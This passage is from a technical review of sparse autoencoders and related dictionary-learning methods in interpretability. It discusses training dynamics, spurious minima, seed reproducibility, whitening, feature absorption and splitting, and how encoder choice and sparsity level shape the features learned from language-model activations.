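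In the middle layers, some dense latents seem to track the current topic. In one text, a pair of latents separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer, and in another the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent in such a pair while the model continued a text. A second language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the eleven pairs with the clearest effects, it rated 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53–80% when they came from other texts. The meaning of these latents may therefore depend on context, which a list of examples from many documents would not reveal.

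These cases show that a feature can violate the sparse prior and still represent something that the language model computes, so poor fit doesn't prove that a feature is an artefact. Nor is poor fit evidence that a feature is meaningful. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy combinations of several sparse features.

The distinction matters in practice because other researchers have added penalties to SAE training to remove dense latents. Such a penalty makes the activities agree better with a sparse prior, but if the language model represents position at every token, the penalty also makes the SAE a less faithful description of the model.

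## What does training add that the objective leaves out?

The comparisons so far have mostly been about which features have the highest score or the lowest loss. A training algorithm may not find those features, because it does not compare all possible dictionaries. It starts from particular weights, usually random ones, and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the loss on the examples it has.

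Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a theorem that separates the things that can go wrong. Suppose one SAE trains on a full data set and another trains on a random fraction of it. As the data grow, the two SAEs converge to the same features, apart from their order, if four conditions hold:

1. Both runs use the same objective.
2. The average loss on each sample approaches the average loss over the whole population.
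3. Training approaches the lowest loss on its sample.
4. All solutions with the lowest population loss have the same features.

A prior is part of the objective and can help satisfy the fourth condition, identifiability. It does not guarantee enough data or that training gets close to the optimum.

### Finding a direction from a random start

Hyvärinen and Oja's stability condition shows that an independent source is a maximum of the score for practically any nonlinearity with the right sign. The condition applies close to the source, but training usually starts far from it. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) studies how an algorithm gets from that distant starting point to the source.

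The artificial data have d dimensions and are Gaussian in every direction except one, called the *spike*. Along the spike, the data are the sum of Gaussian noise and a signal that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so an algorithm can find the spike only from the non-Gaussian distribution along it.

The *overlap* α is the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the spike. It is 1 when the algorithm has found the spike. For a random starting vector in d dimensions, its size is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.1 when d is 100 and 0.01 when d is 10,000.

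The Gaussian directions add nothing to the excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3), so the excess kurtosis of a projection is that of the spike multiplied by α⁴, where α is the overlap. At an overlap of 0.1, it is a ten-thousandth of the spike's. The score is almost flat there, and the weights can change for a long time without getting closer to the spike. Ricci and colleagues call this period the *search phase*.

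The power of 4 is the *information exponent* of the problem. If we write the average score as a constant plus terms in α, α², α³ and so on, the information exponent is the power of α in the first nonzero term after the constant. Here the α term is zero because the data have mean zero, the α² term because whitening has equalised the variances, and the α³ term because the signal is symmetric. With a larger exponent, the score is flatter near the start and the search takes longer.

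### How many examples the search needs

FastICA, the most widely used ICA algorithm, averages over a large batch of n examples and then replaces the whole weight vector in one step. With kurtosis as the score, the useful part of the step points along the spike. Its size is proportional to the slope of α⁴, and so to α³, which is about d^(−3/2) at a random start. The average also contains a random error of about 1/√n in each of the d coordinates, for a total length of about √(d/n). By this rough calculation, the useful part is as large as the error only when n reaches about d⁴.

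Ricci and colleagues prove that finding the spike in a single step from a random start takes on the order of d⁴ examples. With about that many, the step finds the spike almost exactly, but with d³ or fewer, the overlap stays at the level of chance. In their simulations, training made no progress with batches of d² examples but found the spike within a few steps with batches of d⁴.

FastICA also depends on a correction that subtracts the part of the average pointing along the current weights. Its inventors added it to speed up convergence near the solution. Without the correction, the first step would leave the overlap near chance even with unlimited data.

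Online gradient descent takes a small step after each new example and can accumulate weak evidence over many steps. It needs about d³ examples. Any efficient algorithm needs at least about d², and Ricci and colleagues reached this limit by *smoothing* the loss, which replaces its value at each weight vector with an average over directions some distance away. This average includes directions with a larger overlap, so the smoothed loss is less flat near the start.

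| Method | Examples needed | In 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| FastICA, one large step | About d⁴ | 100 million |
| Online gradient descent | About d³ | 1 million |
| Online gradient descent with a smoothed loss | About d² | 10,000 |

These figures omit constant and logarithmic factors. Smoothing also helps only if the score function suits the data. It reaches d² with kurtosis, but does not improve on d³ with the two functions FastICA normally uses.

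The choice of nonlinearity can affect training, which qualifies the earlier finding that it hardly matters. Many nonlinearities have a maximum at the same source, but they can differ in how much data an algorithm needs to reach it. Changing the prior could therefore affect whether training finds the best solution without changing what that solution is.

Rattray and Basalyga had described the same obstacle in 2001. They analysed a Hebbian rule that extracts one non-Gaussian signal from a Gaussian background, using one new example at a time. Near the start, the overlap behaves like a particle that random forces push around in a shallow dip, and it has to cross a barrier before it can grow steadily. Crossing takes about d² examples for a skewed signal and d³ for a symmetric one, which agrees with the later result for online gradient descent.

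The barrier's height relative to the strength of the random forces grows with the learning rate. For a symmetric signal, the learning rate must be no larger than about 1/d². Rattray and Basalyga ran the rule in 100 dimensions at three learning rates, with the same data and starting weights. At the highest rate, the weights stayed near their starting point for the whole simulation, which for the symmetric signal lasted ten million examples. The objective was the same in all three runs, so it can't explain why one failed.

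### Photographs and image classifiers

Ricci and colleagues also ran FastICA on patches from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 2d patches, the loss stayed near its starting value. With 2d², it fell from the first steps, although the theory for artificial data predicts that d² examples are too few.

They suspect that photographs are unusually non-Gaussian. To check, they compared the fourth moment of projections onto a learned edge filter with that of projections onto a random direction. The ratio would be 2 for a Laplace signal in a Gaussian background, and it appeared to be larger for photographs. But the estimate still changed with patch size, so the explanation is incomplete. Photographs also contain edges at many positions and angles rather than a single spike. A random start may therefore be more likely to lie near a useful direction, but the theory doesn't cover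 this case.

In the same paper, Ricci and colleagues followed three convolutional networks as they learned to classify ImageNet photographs, with no sparse prior and no reward for non-Gaussian responses. They measured the excess kurtosis of the projections of image patches onto each network's first-layer filters. The kurtosis was close to zero at first, rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and then levelled off. Rough oriented filters appeared in one of the networks, AlexNet, during the sharp rise and became clearer later.

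The low starting value is surprising, because Eichhorn and colleagues had found nearly Laplace responses even for random directions in whitened patches. The difference may come from how the patches were prepared.

The timing fits the idea that classifiers and ICA respond to the same structure in photographs, but it doesn't show that training selected for heavy tails. Edge filters have heavy-tailed responses, so kurtosis would rise when they formed even if the network learned them only because edges help distinguish objects.

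### Coarse features come first

If some directions are easier to find than others, the length of training affects which features a dictionary contains. Rattray and Basalyga calculated that leaving the starting region takes the least time for signals with large skewness or kurtosis. An algorithm that extracts one signal at a time should therefore tend to find these signals first.

Sparse coding models trained on photographs also learn features in a characteristic order. *Sparse coding predicts a spectral bias* (Ligeralde, 2022) reports that features with low spatial frequencies, which represent coarse detail, emerge before those with high frequencies. This order appeared in both an overcomplete version of Olshausen and Field's model and the spiking network of Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese.

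The abstract offers two explanations. Fine features may need more data because specifying them accurately takes more information. Coarse features may also improve the reconstruction and the sparseness of the code more when they develop early. Olshausen and Field's filter also leaves extra variance at coarse scales, which could speed up the learning of coarse features.

In mice, the stimuli that best drive cells in the primary visual cortex shift towards higher spatial frequencies during normal development. This could happen because every cell's preference shifts, or because cells that prefer fine detail develop later. The models suggest that late development accounts for at least part of the change. Recordings from the same cells over time could test this.

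### A stopping point with the wrong features

Training can also leave its starting region and still stop in the wrong place. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two latents and two true features, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only one feature is active at a time, always with an activity of 1. The SAE keeps only the most active latent for each item.

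In the best solution, each latent represents one feature and the loss is zero. Suppose instead that the first latent has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder weights (½, ½), and the second latent's weights are all zero. The first latent has activity 1 for either feature and reconstructs both as (½, ½). The squared error is ½ for each feature, so the total loss is 1.

Changing the decoder alone can't reduce this loss, because (½, ½) is already the average of the two features. Changing the first latent's encoder alone can't reduce it either, because an activity of 1 gives the smallest possible error with this decoder. No choice of weights for a single latent can bring the loss below 1.

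Any improvement must therefore come from the second latent, but this latent is *dead*, meaning it never activates. It has no effect on the reconstruction, so the gradient does not change its weights. A small random change to these weights wouldn't help, because the first latent would still be more active and the SAE would keep that one.

Tang and colleagues call such a point a spurious partial minimum. They prove that one exists for every way of dividing the true features among the latents that gives some latent two or more features, as long as an encoder can produce that division.

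The theorem does not show how often training ends at one of these partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement. Gradient descent changes both together, so it may escape them. The proof also relies on an approximation that treats the features one at a time, which is accurate only when they are very rarely active.

The example explains why a common trick works. Many researchers reset dead latents during training to point towards data that the SAE reconstructs badly. Tang and colleagues tried this on an SAE with 131,072 latents, trained on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and got a lower final loss. The lower loss is evidence that the SAE had been in a poor region, but it doesn't show that the reset latents became true components.

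They also found a case with four known features in which the reconstruction loss was almost zero but none of the features had been recovered. When there are more latents than true features, many dictionaries can reconstruct the data equally well, so this failure can occur even at the lowest loss and is not caused by training. Their analysis of this loss leaves out the L1 penalty, which might favour some of these dictionaries over others.

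### Near-perfect reconstruction without the true features

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran a larger experiment that did include the L1 penalty, training ReLU SAEs on artificial data with 256 true features in 64 dimensions. Each feature was active on about 3% of items, so an item typically had about eight active features. In most settings, some features were in nested pairs, where the "child" could be active only when its "parent" was.

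Plascencia tested when an SAE recovers the true dictionary and when it merges nested features into one latent, following a protocol that another researcher had published as an open problem. Recovery counted as full only if each of the 256 features had its own latent, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between the feature's direction and the latent's. Plascencia tested ten combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size, with 20 random starts for each, and used all 262,144 examples in every training step.

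None of the 200 runs recovered the full dictionary, and none contained a merged latent. Across all runs, only 215 of 51,200 possible feature matches were made. The reconstructions were still nearly perfect, with a squared error of at most about 0.1% of the signal.

The latents moved towards the true features during training but stopped well short of them. In each setting, the median cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was between 0.47 and 0.73, while the closest of 256 random directions in 64 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.35.

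The code was also far too dense. On an average item, 23% to 48% of the latents were active, 10 to 28 times the true rate. This count includes extremely small activities, so a stricter definition of "active" might give a lower figure. Still, the trained code did not have the expected sparseness, even though the data came from a sparse sum of features and the loss penalised activity. Someone looking only at the activities might have concluded that the data weren't sparse.

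The loss fell in two stages. The reconstruction error dropped sharply within a few thousand updates, and then the sparsity penalty fell very slowly while the directions rotated. Plascencia therefore checked whether the runs had stopped too early. In the setting with the best median cosine, doubling the training from 200,000 to 400,000 updates raised the median only from 0.727 to 0.729.

The second check replaced the full-data updates with random batches of 4,096 examples, which is closer to how researchers train SAEs. The median cosine reached about 0.74 within 60,000 steps and stayed there. Since this method was 64 times faster, Plascencia used it for all 165 combinations in the protocol, a further 3,300 runs. Again there were no full recoveries and no merges, although a third of these runs had too few latents for a full recovery.

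These checks make it unlikely that short training or full-data updates caused the result. They don't show that training missed the lowest-loss solution, because nobody knows what that solution is for this SAE. Theory predicts merging in a case with two features and an exact solver for the activities, but the SAE had 256 features and a fixed encoder. Plascencia leaves open whether the encoder, the number of features, the finite data or the training path caused the difference.

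The type of SAE may matter too. In Tang and colleagues' test, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, a TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features at the same cosine threshold, while a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty recovered none. This test was easier than Plascencia's in some respects, because the features were less crowded and there were 16 latents for every feature. We can't conclude that TopK would have succeeded on Plascencia's data, but the result shows that not every SAE has to fail.

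### What a simple encoder cannot infer

Another possible cause is the amortisation gap, the accuracy an SAE loses by predicting the activities in one pass. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and Klindt, 2024) proves that the gap exists even when the data contain enough information to determine the right activities.

A likely reason is that active latents in an ordinary SAE, unlike active units in sparse coding, don't inhibit their neighbours. A latent can therefore respond to a neighbour's feature when its own is absent.

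The proof works by counting dimensions. Suppose N features share a space of M dimensions, where M is smaller than N. Across N items that each contain a different single feature, the true activities vary in N independent ways. Before the nonlinearity, the encoder's outputs are weighted sums of M numbers, so they can vary in at most M independent ways. The nonlinearity can make up some of the difference but, by the theorem, not all of it if two or more features can be active together.

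O'Neill and Klindt measured the effect on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. They first gave the methods the true dictionary and trained only the encoders. An encoder with an extra hidden layer predicted the activities almost 10% better than a standard SAE encoder, measured by correlation with the true activities. Solving a separate minimisation for each item worked best.

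When each method also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding and the SAE with the larger encoder did better than the standard SAE, and their dictionaries matched the true one about 10% more closely. A weak encoder can therefore harm the features themselves, which makes sense because the dictionary update relies on the inferred activities.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found, on artificial data, that giving a trained SAE a better encoder did not meaningfully improve recovery of the true activities. The study kept the SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, an iterative algorithm that solves the L1 problem separately for each item. When FISTA used the true dictionary instead, recovery was almost perfect for every size tested, from 50 to 10,000 features.

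The learned dictionary was therefore the larger problem, because exact inference can't compensate for directions that are substantially wrong. This is consistent with O'Neill and Klindt's result, since an encoder may damage the dictionary during training, and replacing the encoder afterwards would not repair it.

The simplified encoder can't be the whole cause, however, because finding a large dictionary is evidently hard even without it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested classical dictionary learning, which uses FISTA throughout training. With 100 features, its correlation with the true activities rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 examples, while more data did not close the gap for SAEs. With 10,000 features, classical learning also did badly, with a correlation of about 0.3.

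On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, a classifier that used the activities from classical learning was right on 95.8% of texts on average, compared with 94.6% for one that used a TopK SAE and 95.6% for one that used the original activations. This small advantage shows that the activities are useful for classification, but it can't show that the dictionary is correct, because the true components are unknown.

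### Different starting weights

The most direct way to test the effect of the training path is to change only the random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

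The latents in the two SAEs were paired one-to-one to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this standard, 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B.

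Adding SAEs with different random starts produced matches for only some of the unmatched latents. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. The proportion of shared latents fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many local minima of the loss, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' theory. But runs can also differ because several dictionaries are equally good, and in that case better optimisation would not make the runs agree.

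Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for this second explanation. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared in the other runs, counting a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

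The features that almost never reappeared had little effect individually. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. Together, though, they spanned largely the same subspace in every run. This suggests that different starting points led the SAEs to divide the same subspace into different directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues also varied how the SAEs were initialized. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized new SAEs with the features that had reappeared most often. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones and consisted mainly of stable features. SAEs initialized with the least stable features did much worse.

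A better initialization can make features more reproducible while barely worsening reconstruction. In one test, however, further training moved some of the stable features towards less stable directions. Some unstable directions may therefore help lower the loss rather than being failures of training.

The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features matched under a strict criterion. After 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether the features have settled, as it was in Plascencia's experiment.

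*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) found more agreement between SAEs of different sizes, which it compared on two text embedding models. About 70% of the features in an SAE with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. This fits the paper's theory, which predicts that a dictionary with a suitable level of sparsity recovers the most common true components first and keeps them as it grows.

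The prediction depends on training reaching a loss within a constant factor of the optimum while using few enough features per item. Plascencia's SAEs had very low reconstruction errors but far too many active latents, so the theory's guarantee doesn't apply to them. The 70% figure also describes the features of a small dictionary, which should be the most common ones according to the theory. Much of a large dictionary could still depend on the starting weights. If a dictionary were frozen at its random starting values, all its directions would depend on them.

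### Whitening as a remedy

SAE researchers have rarely used whitening. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, first tested it on two-dimensional artificial data. With so few dimensions, they could calculate the sparseness of the activities for every pair of directions instead of relying on training. The sparsest solutions were the ones that best recovered the true components only after whitening, which also broadened the peaks around those solutions.

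They then trained pairs of SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, one with whitening and one without. Their benchmark included three tests of individual latents. The first measures how well a single latent identifies a known concept. The second checks whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from using a misleading cue, such as gender when predicting a profession. The third checks whether removing the latents linked to one class affects only that class. Higher scores are better.

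| Test | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a concept from one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a misleading cue | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Affecting only the intended class | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

Whitening improved scores on all three tests for ReLU SAEs. For TopK SAEs, only the improvement on the first test was statistically significant. Reconstruction became slightly worse for both types. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening gives noisy directions as much weight as informative ones, so the SAE may use part of its capacity on noise.

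It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from easier training. Whitening also changes the objective, because the SAE computes the sparsity penalty from activities in the whitened space. In the two-dimensional example, whitening changed the sparsest solution, so even a perfect optimiser would have found different features. To separate the two effects, researchers could train SAEs with and without whitening, from several random starts, on data with known components, and compare the losses they reach and the features they recover.

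## Which properties of SAE features come from the method?

An SAE could mislead us about a network even if training always reached the lowest loss, because the objective favours some dictionaries over others whatever the network represents. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet in dictionary learning with an L1 penalty, nonnegative activities and unit-length dictionary directions. The conditions assume nothing about how the data arose. However, they don't account for an SAE's encoder, and training may stop short of the optimum.

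### Which features can exist side by side

Consider two features with directions w₁ and w₂ and activities z₁ and z₂. We can subtract a little of the second activity from the first and make up for it by tilting the second direction towards the first:

z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ = (z₁ − εz₂)w₁ + z₂(w₂ + εw₁)

Both sides give the same reconstruction, so their losses can differ only in the penalty. The first activity has fallen by εz₂. The second direction is now longer by a factor of about 1 + ε cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions, and rescaling it to length 1 raises the second activity by about εz₂ cos θ. The sum of the activities therefore falls by about εz₂(1 − cos θ), which lowers the penalty at every angle except zero.

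The obstacle is that activities can't be negative. If feature 2 is active on an item where feature 1 is off, z₁ − εz₂ falls below zero there. To avoid this, we would have to raise the first activity by a constant on every item and let the bias cancel the rise. The constant must be ε times the largest value that z₂ takes while z₁ is zero, and the penalty charges for it on every item. The pair is stable if this costs at least as much as the change saves:

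(1 − cos θ) × average of z₂ ≤ largest z₂ while z₁ = 0

The reverse change, which adds a little of z₂ to z₁, gives a lower limit on the left side, equal to the smallest value of z₂ when z₁ = 0.

With more than two features, the range between the limits becomes a *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains a set of points. Each point lists the other features' activities while feature 1 is off, each divided by that feature's average. Dorrell's condition requires the list of values of 1 − cos θ, one for each other feature, to lie inside this hull.

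Suppose two independent features are each active on 5% of items, always with an activity of 1. The left side of the inequality is then at most 0.1, while z₂ ranges from 0 to 1 when feature 1 is off, so the pair is stable at any angle. Strongly correlated features can also be stable if each sometimes appears at full strength without the other.

Suppose feature 1 is "dog" and feature 2 is "labrador". Every labrador is a dog, so "labrador" is never active while "dog" is off, and both limits are zero. The condition then requires 1 − cos θ to be zero, so the two features must have the same direction. At any other angle, moving some of the dog direction into the labrador feature lowers the loss. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a feature that is active only when another one is, even if the network represents both.

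### Absorption and splitting

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found the outcome of this process in language models. They first reproduced it on artificial data with four perpendicular features. One feature, the "parent", was active on 25% of items and the other three on 5% each, always with an activity of 1. When all four were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. They then made one of the rarer features a "child", active only when the parent was, still on 5% of items. The child's latent now pointed along the sum of the parent and child directions, and the parent's latent switched off whenever the child was present. They call this *feature absorption*.

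We can calculate the SAE's gain if we ignore the small errors that the L1 penalty causes by shrinking activities. The sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1 has length 1.41, so the child's latent needs an activity of 1.41 to represent both.

| | One latent per feature | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | Active on 25% of items, activity 1 | Active on 20% of items, activity 1 |
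| Child's latent | Active on 5% of items, activity 1 | Active on 5% of items, activity 1.41 |
| Average sum of activities | 0.300 | 0.271 |
| Average number of active latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Absorption lowers the L1 penalty by about 10% and would lower a penalty on the number of active latents by 17%. Reconstruction is just as good, so absorption raises no term in the loss.

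In Gemma-2-2B, one latent appeared to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score was a fairly good 0.81 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). But it stayed off for "short", where a latent for variants of that word was active instead. This second latent had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier uses to recognise an initial S, about a fifth of the first latent's cosine. But its activity was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

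Chanin and colleagues confirmed by intervention that the S direction in the "short" latent affected the model's preference for the correct first letter. Switching off this latent reduced that preference far more than switching off any other latent did. After they removed the S direction from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

The model had the information that "short" starts with S, but the SAE moved it out of the first latent. Someone who looked only at that latent would wrongly conclude that the model treats "short" as an exception to its concept of words starting with S. A similar gap would be more serious in a latent meant to detect bias or deception, because the examples that activate it most would not reveal the cases it misses.

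Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, but no width or sparsity level eliminated it. They suggest penalties that treat related features as a group, or a second SAE that breaks up the first one's dictionary directions, but they didn't test either. A group penalty would also require an assumption about which features belong together.

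*Feature splitting* is the other common way a hierarchy disappears. A small SAE may have one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger one has separate latents for its digits, its letters and encoded ASCII characters. Dorrell shows that mutually exclusive categories like these are stable if their directions are perpendicular and some items belong to none of them. If at least half of the items belong to none, the categories are stable whatever the angles between their directions. Absorption also makes categories mutually exclusive, by narrowing the parent to something like "dog, but not labrador".

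We therefore can't infer from splitting that a network lacks a general concept of base64 text, because the objective would split the concept either way. A related distortion occurs when a concept has no latent. If the dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", the best direction for "dog" includes some of the labrador direction, because some of the dogs it has to reconstruct are labradors.

Dorrell checked the theory on an SAE for the language model GPT-2 small. On the kind of text used for training, none of the 14 million ordered pairs among 3,700 latents violated the condition, though some did on some unfamiliar data. The test is lenient, because a pair can pass if the child is active without its parent on a single token. Passing rules out a strict hierarchy, but the test can miss a latent that is almost never active without another.

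### Why common variables split into opposite latents

Dorrell's analysis of one-dimensional data shows when the ban on negative activities produces opposite pairs like those among Sun and colleagues' dense latents.

An SAE reconstructs each value as its bias plus or minus some activity. One latent covers values above the bias, and a second, pointing the other way, covers values below it. If the penalty is weak, the reconstruction is nearly perfect, so the activities sum to the total distance of the data from the bias. This distance is smallest when the bias is the median of the data.

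Suppose a variable is 0 on 40% of tokens, 1 on 30% and 2 on 30%. With a baseline of 0, one latent is enough, and its average activity is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. With a baseline of 1, the median, two latents are needed. One is active on the 30% of tokens where the value is 2 and the other on the 40% where it is 0, so their combined average activity is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. If the variable were 0 on more than half of the tokens, the median would be 0, and a single latent would be optimal.

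A variable that is active more than half the time therefore becomes two latents, neither of which can be active on more than half of the tokens. This agrees with the observation that dense latents in trained SAEs are active on no more than 50% of tokens. Dorrell proves that two latents are always enough in one dimension, even if some values form a separate cluster far from the rest.

The network may have a single quantity that is almost always present, which an SAE with nonnegative latents represents as a pair of latents, one for each sign. A reader who looked at the histogram of either latent could wrongly conclude that the feature is usually absent, and could mistake the pair for two opposed concepts. SAEs whose latents can be negative don't produce these pairs, but a single latent may combine two unrelated concepts that happen to point in opposite directions, so each sign needs its own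 interpretation.

### Why wider dictionaries keep splitting

The L1 penalty does not stop features from splitting, even once the dictionary has a latent for every concept.

If an item activates two latents with different directions, a single latent that points straight at the item can reconstruct it equally well with less total activity, just as a straight line between two points is shorter than a detour. If latents are plentiful, the best dictionary therefore activates at most one latent for each item.

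Items can share a latent only if they lie on the same *ray*, a half-line that starts at the baseline. So the optimal number of latents is the number of rays needed to reach all the data, apart from items so close to the baseline that encoding them isn't worth the penalty. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on data shaped like a cross, and only four became active, one for each arm. The opposite latents in one dimension are a special case, since the baseline divides a line into two rays.

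A language model's activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and few activations are likely to lie on exactly the same ray. In the limit of large SAE width, each activation would get its own latent. Real SAEs are far narrower, so the result shows only how they tend to change as they widen. A researcher who trained larger and larger SAEs could mistake the ever finer categories for an endless supply of concepts in the network. Dorrell offers no remedy for this, and researchers can't tell from the loss alone which width yields categories that match the network's own.

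### The geometry that each encoder assumes

Dorrell's conditions describe the best activities for each item, but an SAE can produce only the activities its encoder can compute. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) studies this restriction through each latent's *receptive field*, which here means the set of network activations that make the latent active.

A ReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged, which produces the same kind of boundary. A TopK latent's value must also be among the k largest, which gives it a more flexible receptive field made up of wedges. However, TopK uses the same number of latents for every item.

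| Encoder | Concepts it can isolate | Concepts it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | Those that a flat boundary separates from all others | Those that differ from others in magnitude or need a curved boundary |
| TopK | Those that differ in direction and have the same number of dimensions | Those with more dimensions than K |

Hindupur and colleagues first tested these predictions on points in two dimensions, grouped into clusters that each stood for a concept. No straight line could separate the clusters closest to the origin from the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 score of 1 on a distant cluster, but no more than 0.5 on one near the origin. TopK did rather poorly on both.

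Their second data set had five clusters, of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, in a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension. The six-dimensional cluster needed a K of 8. A TopK SAE with a small K would therefore reconstruct simple concepts well and complex ones badly. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the more complex clusters and reconstructed nearly all of them well.

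The same differences appeared in trained networks. Hindupur and colleagues trained a small transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar and looked for latents that matched parts of speech. The parts of speech differed in their number of dimensions, so TopK needed a different K for each. ReLU and JumpReLU had low F1 scores that peaked at different sparsity levels for different parts of speech. On an image model's activations for ten classes of photographs, both encoders' scores also varied by class.

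If no latent matches a part of speech, the transformer may still represent it, and another encoder may find it in the same activations. Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE, which stores a reference point for each latent and activates the latents whose points are closest to the input. Its best latents reached an F1 score of 1 on both kinds of cluster, on the parts of speech and on some of the image classes.

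SpaDE replaces one assumption with another, that concepts are far apart. It can also produce latents that respond only to special cases of a concept. The experiments used mutually exclusive concepts, so they don't show how well it handles overlapping ones. Hindupur and colleagues present it as an example of matching an encoder to the data, not as the best SAE for every purpose.

A group of latents can sometimes represent a concept that no single latent can. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves when this is possible for ReLU latents. A single latent can isolate a concept only if the convex hull of the concept's examples doesn't touch the convex hull of all other examples. A group of latents that must all be active together only needs the convex hull of the concept's examples to contain no other examples. Such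 a group could isolate a cluster surrounded by other examples, which a single latent can't do because its boundary is flat.

No group of jointly active latents could isolate a ring of activations from a cluster at its centre, because the ring's convex hull includes the centre. This can happen in hierarchies. If the activations for labradors lie in the middle of those for other dogs, no such group represents "dogs other than labradors". The theorems describe what suitable encoder weights could achieve, but training may not find those weights.

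Computing all activities in a single step also discourages SAEs from learning similar directions. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary SAEs with one that selects latents one at a time. After each selection, it subtracts that latent's contribution and selects the latent that best matches the remainder. When trained on handwritten digits, this SAE learned directions that overlapped more than those of the ordinary SAEs, but the directions it selected for any one image overlapped less. It tended to begin with shapes that resembled whole digits and then add individual pen strokes.

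We might conclude from an ordinary SAE that a network's concepts are nearly perpendicular and have no hierarchy, when the encoder has just made other dictionaries hard to use. The step-by-step method is also biased, because it always picks the largest contribution first, so some of the progression from coarse to fine would appear with any data. It also needs a separate step for every active latent, and handwritten digits are much simpler than a language model's activations.

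### A sparsity level set too low or too high

With any of these encoders, the researcher must choose the SAE's L0, the average number of latents active per token. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a poor choice changes the features the SAE learns, although many papers treat L0 as a free choice between a sparser code and a more accurate reconstruction.

An SAE can lower its average error by mixing a second feature into a latent's direction. Suppose that a latent represents feature A, that feature B is present in half of the items with A, and that sparsity keeps the SAE from activating a second latent. If the latent points only along A, the missing B causes a squared error of 1 in half of the cases, or 0.5 on average. If its direction also includes half of B, no item is reconstructed exactly, but the squared error is only 0.25 in every case. If B is rarer than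 usual when A is present, the best correction can be a negative amount of B.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with five features, of which an average of two were active at a time. The first feature tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. Another SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct dictionary, but training moved it away. Its latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the first feature's direction. When they reversed the correlations, the latents acquired a negative component instead.

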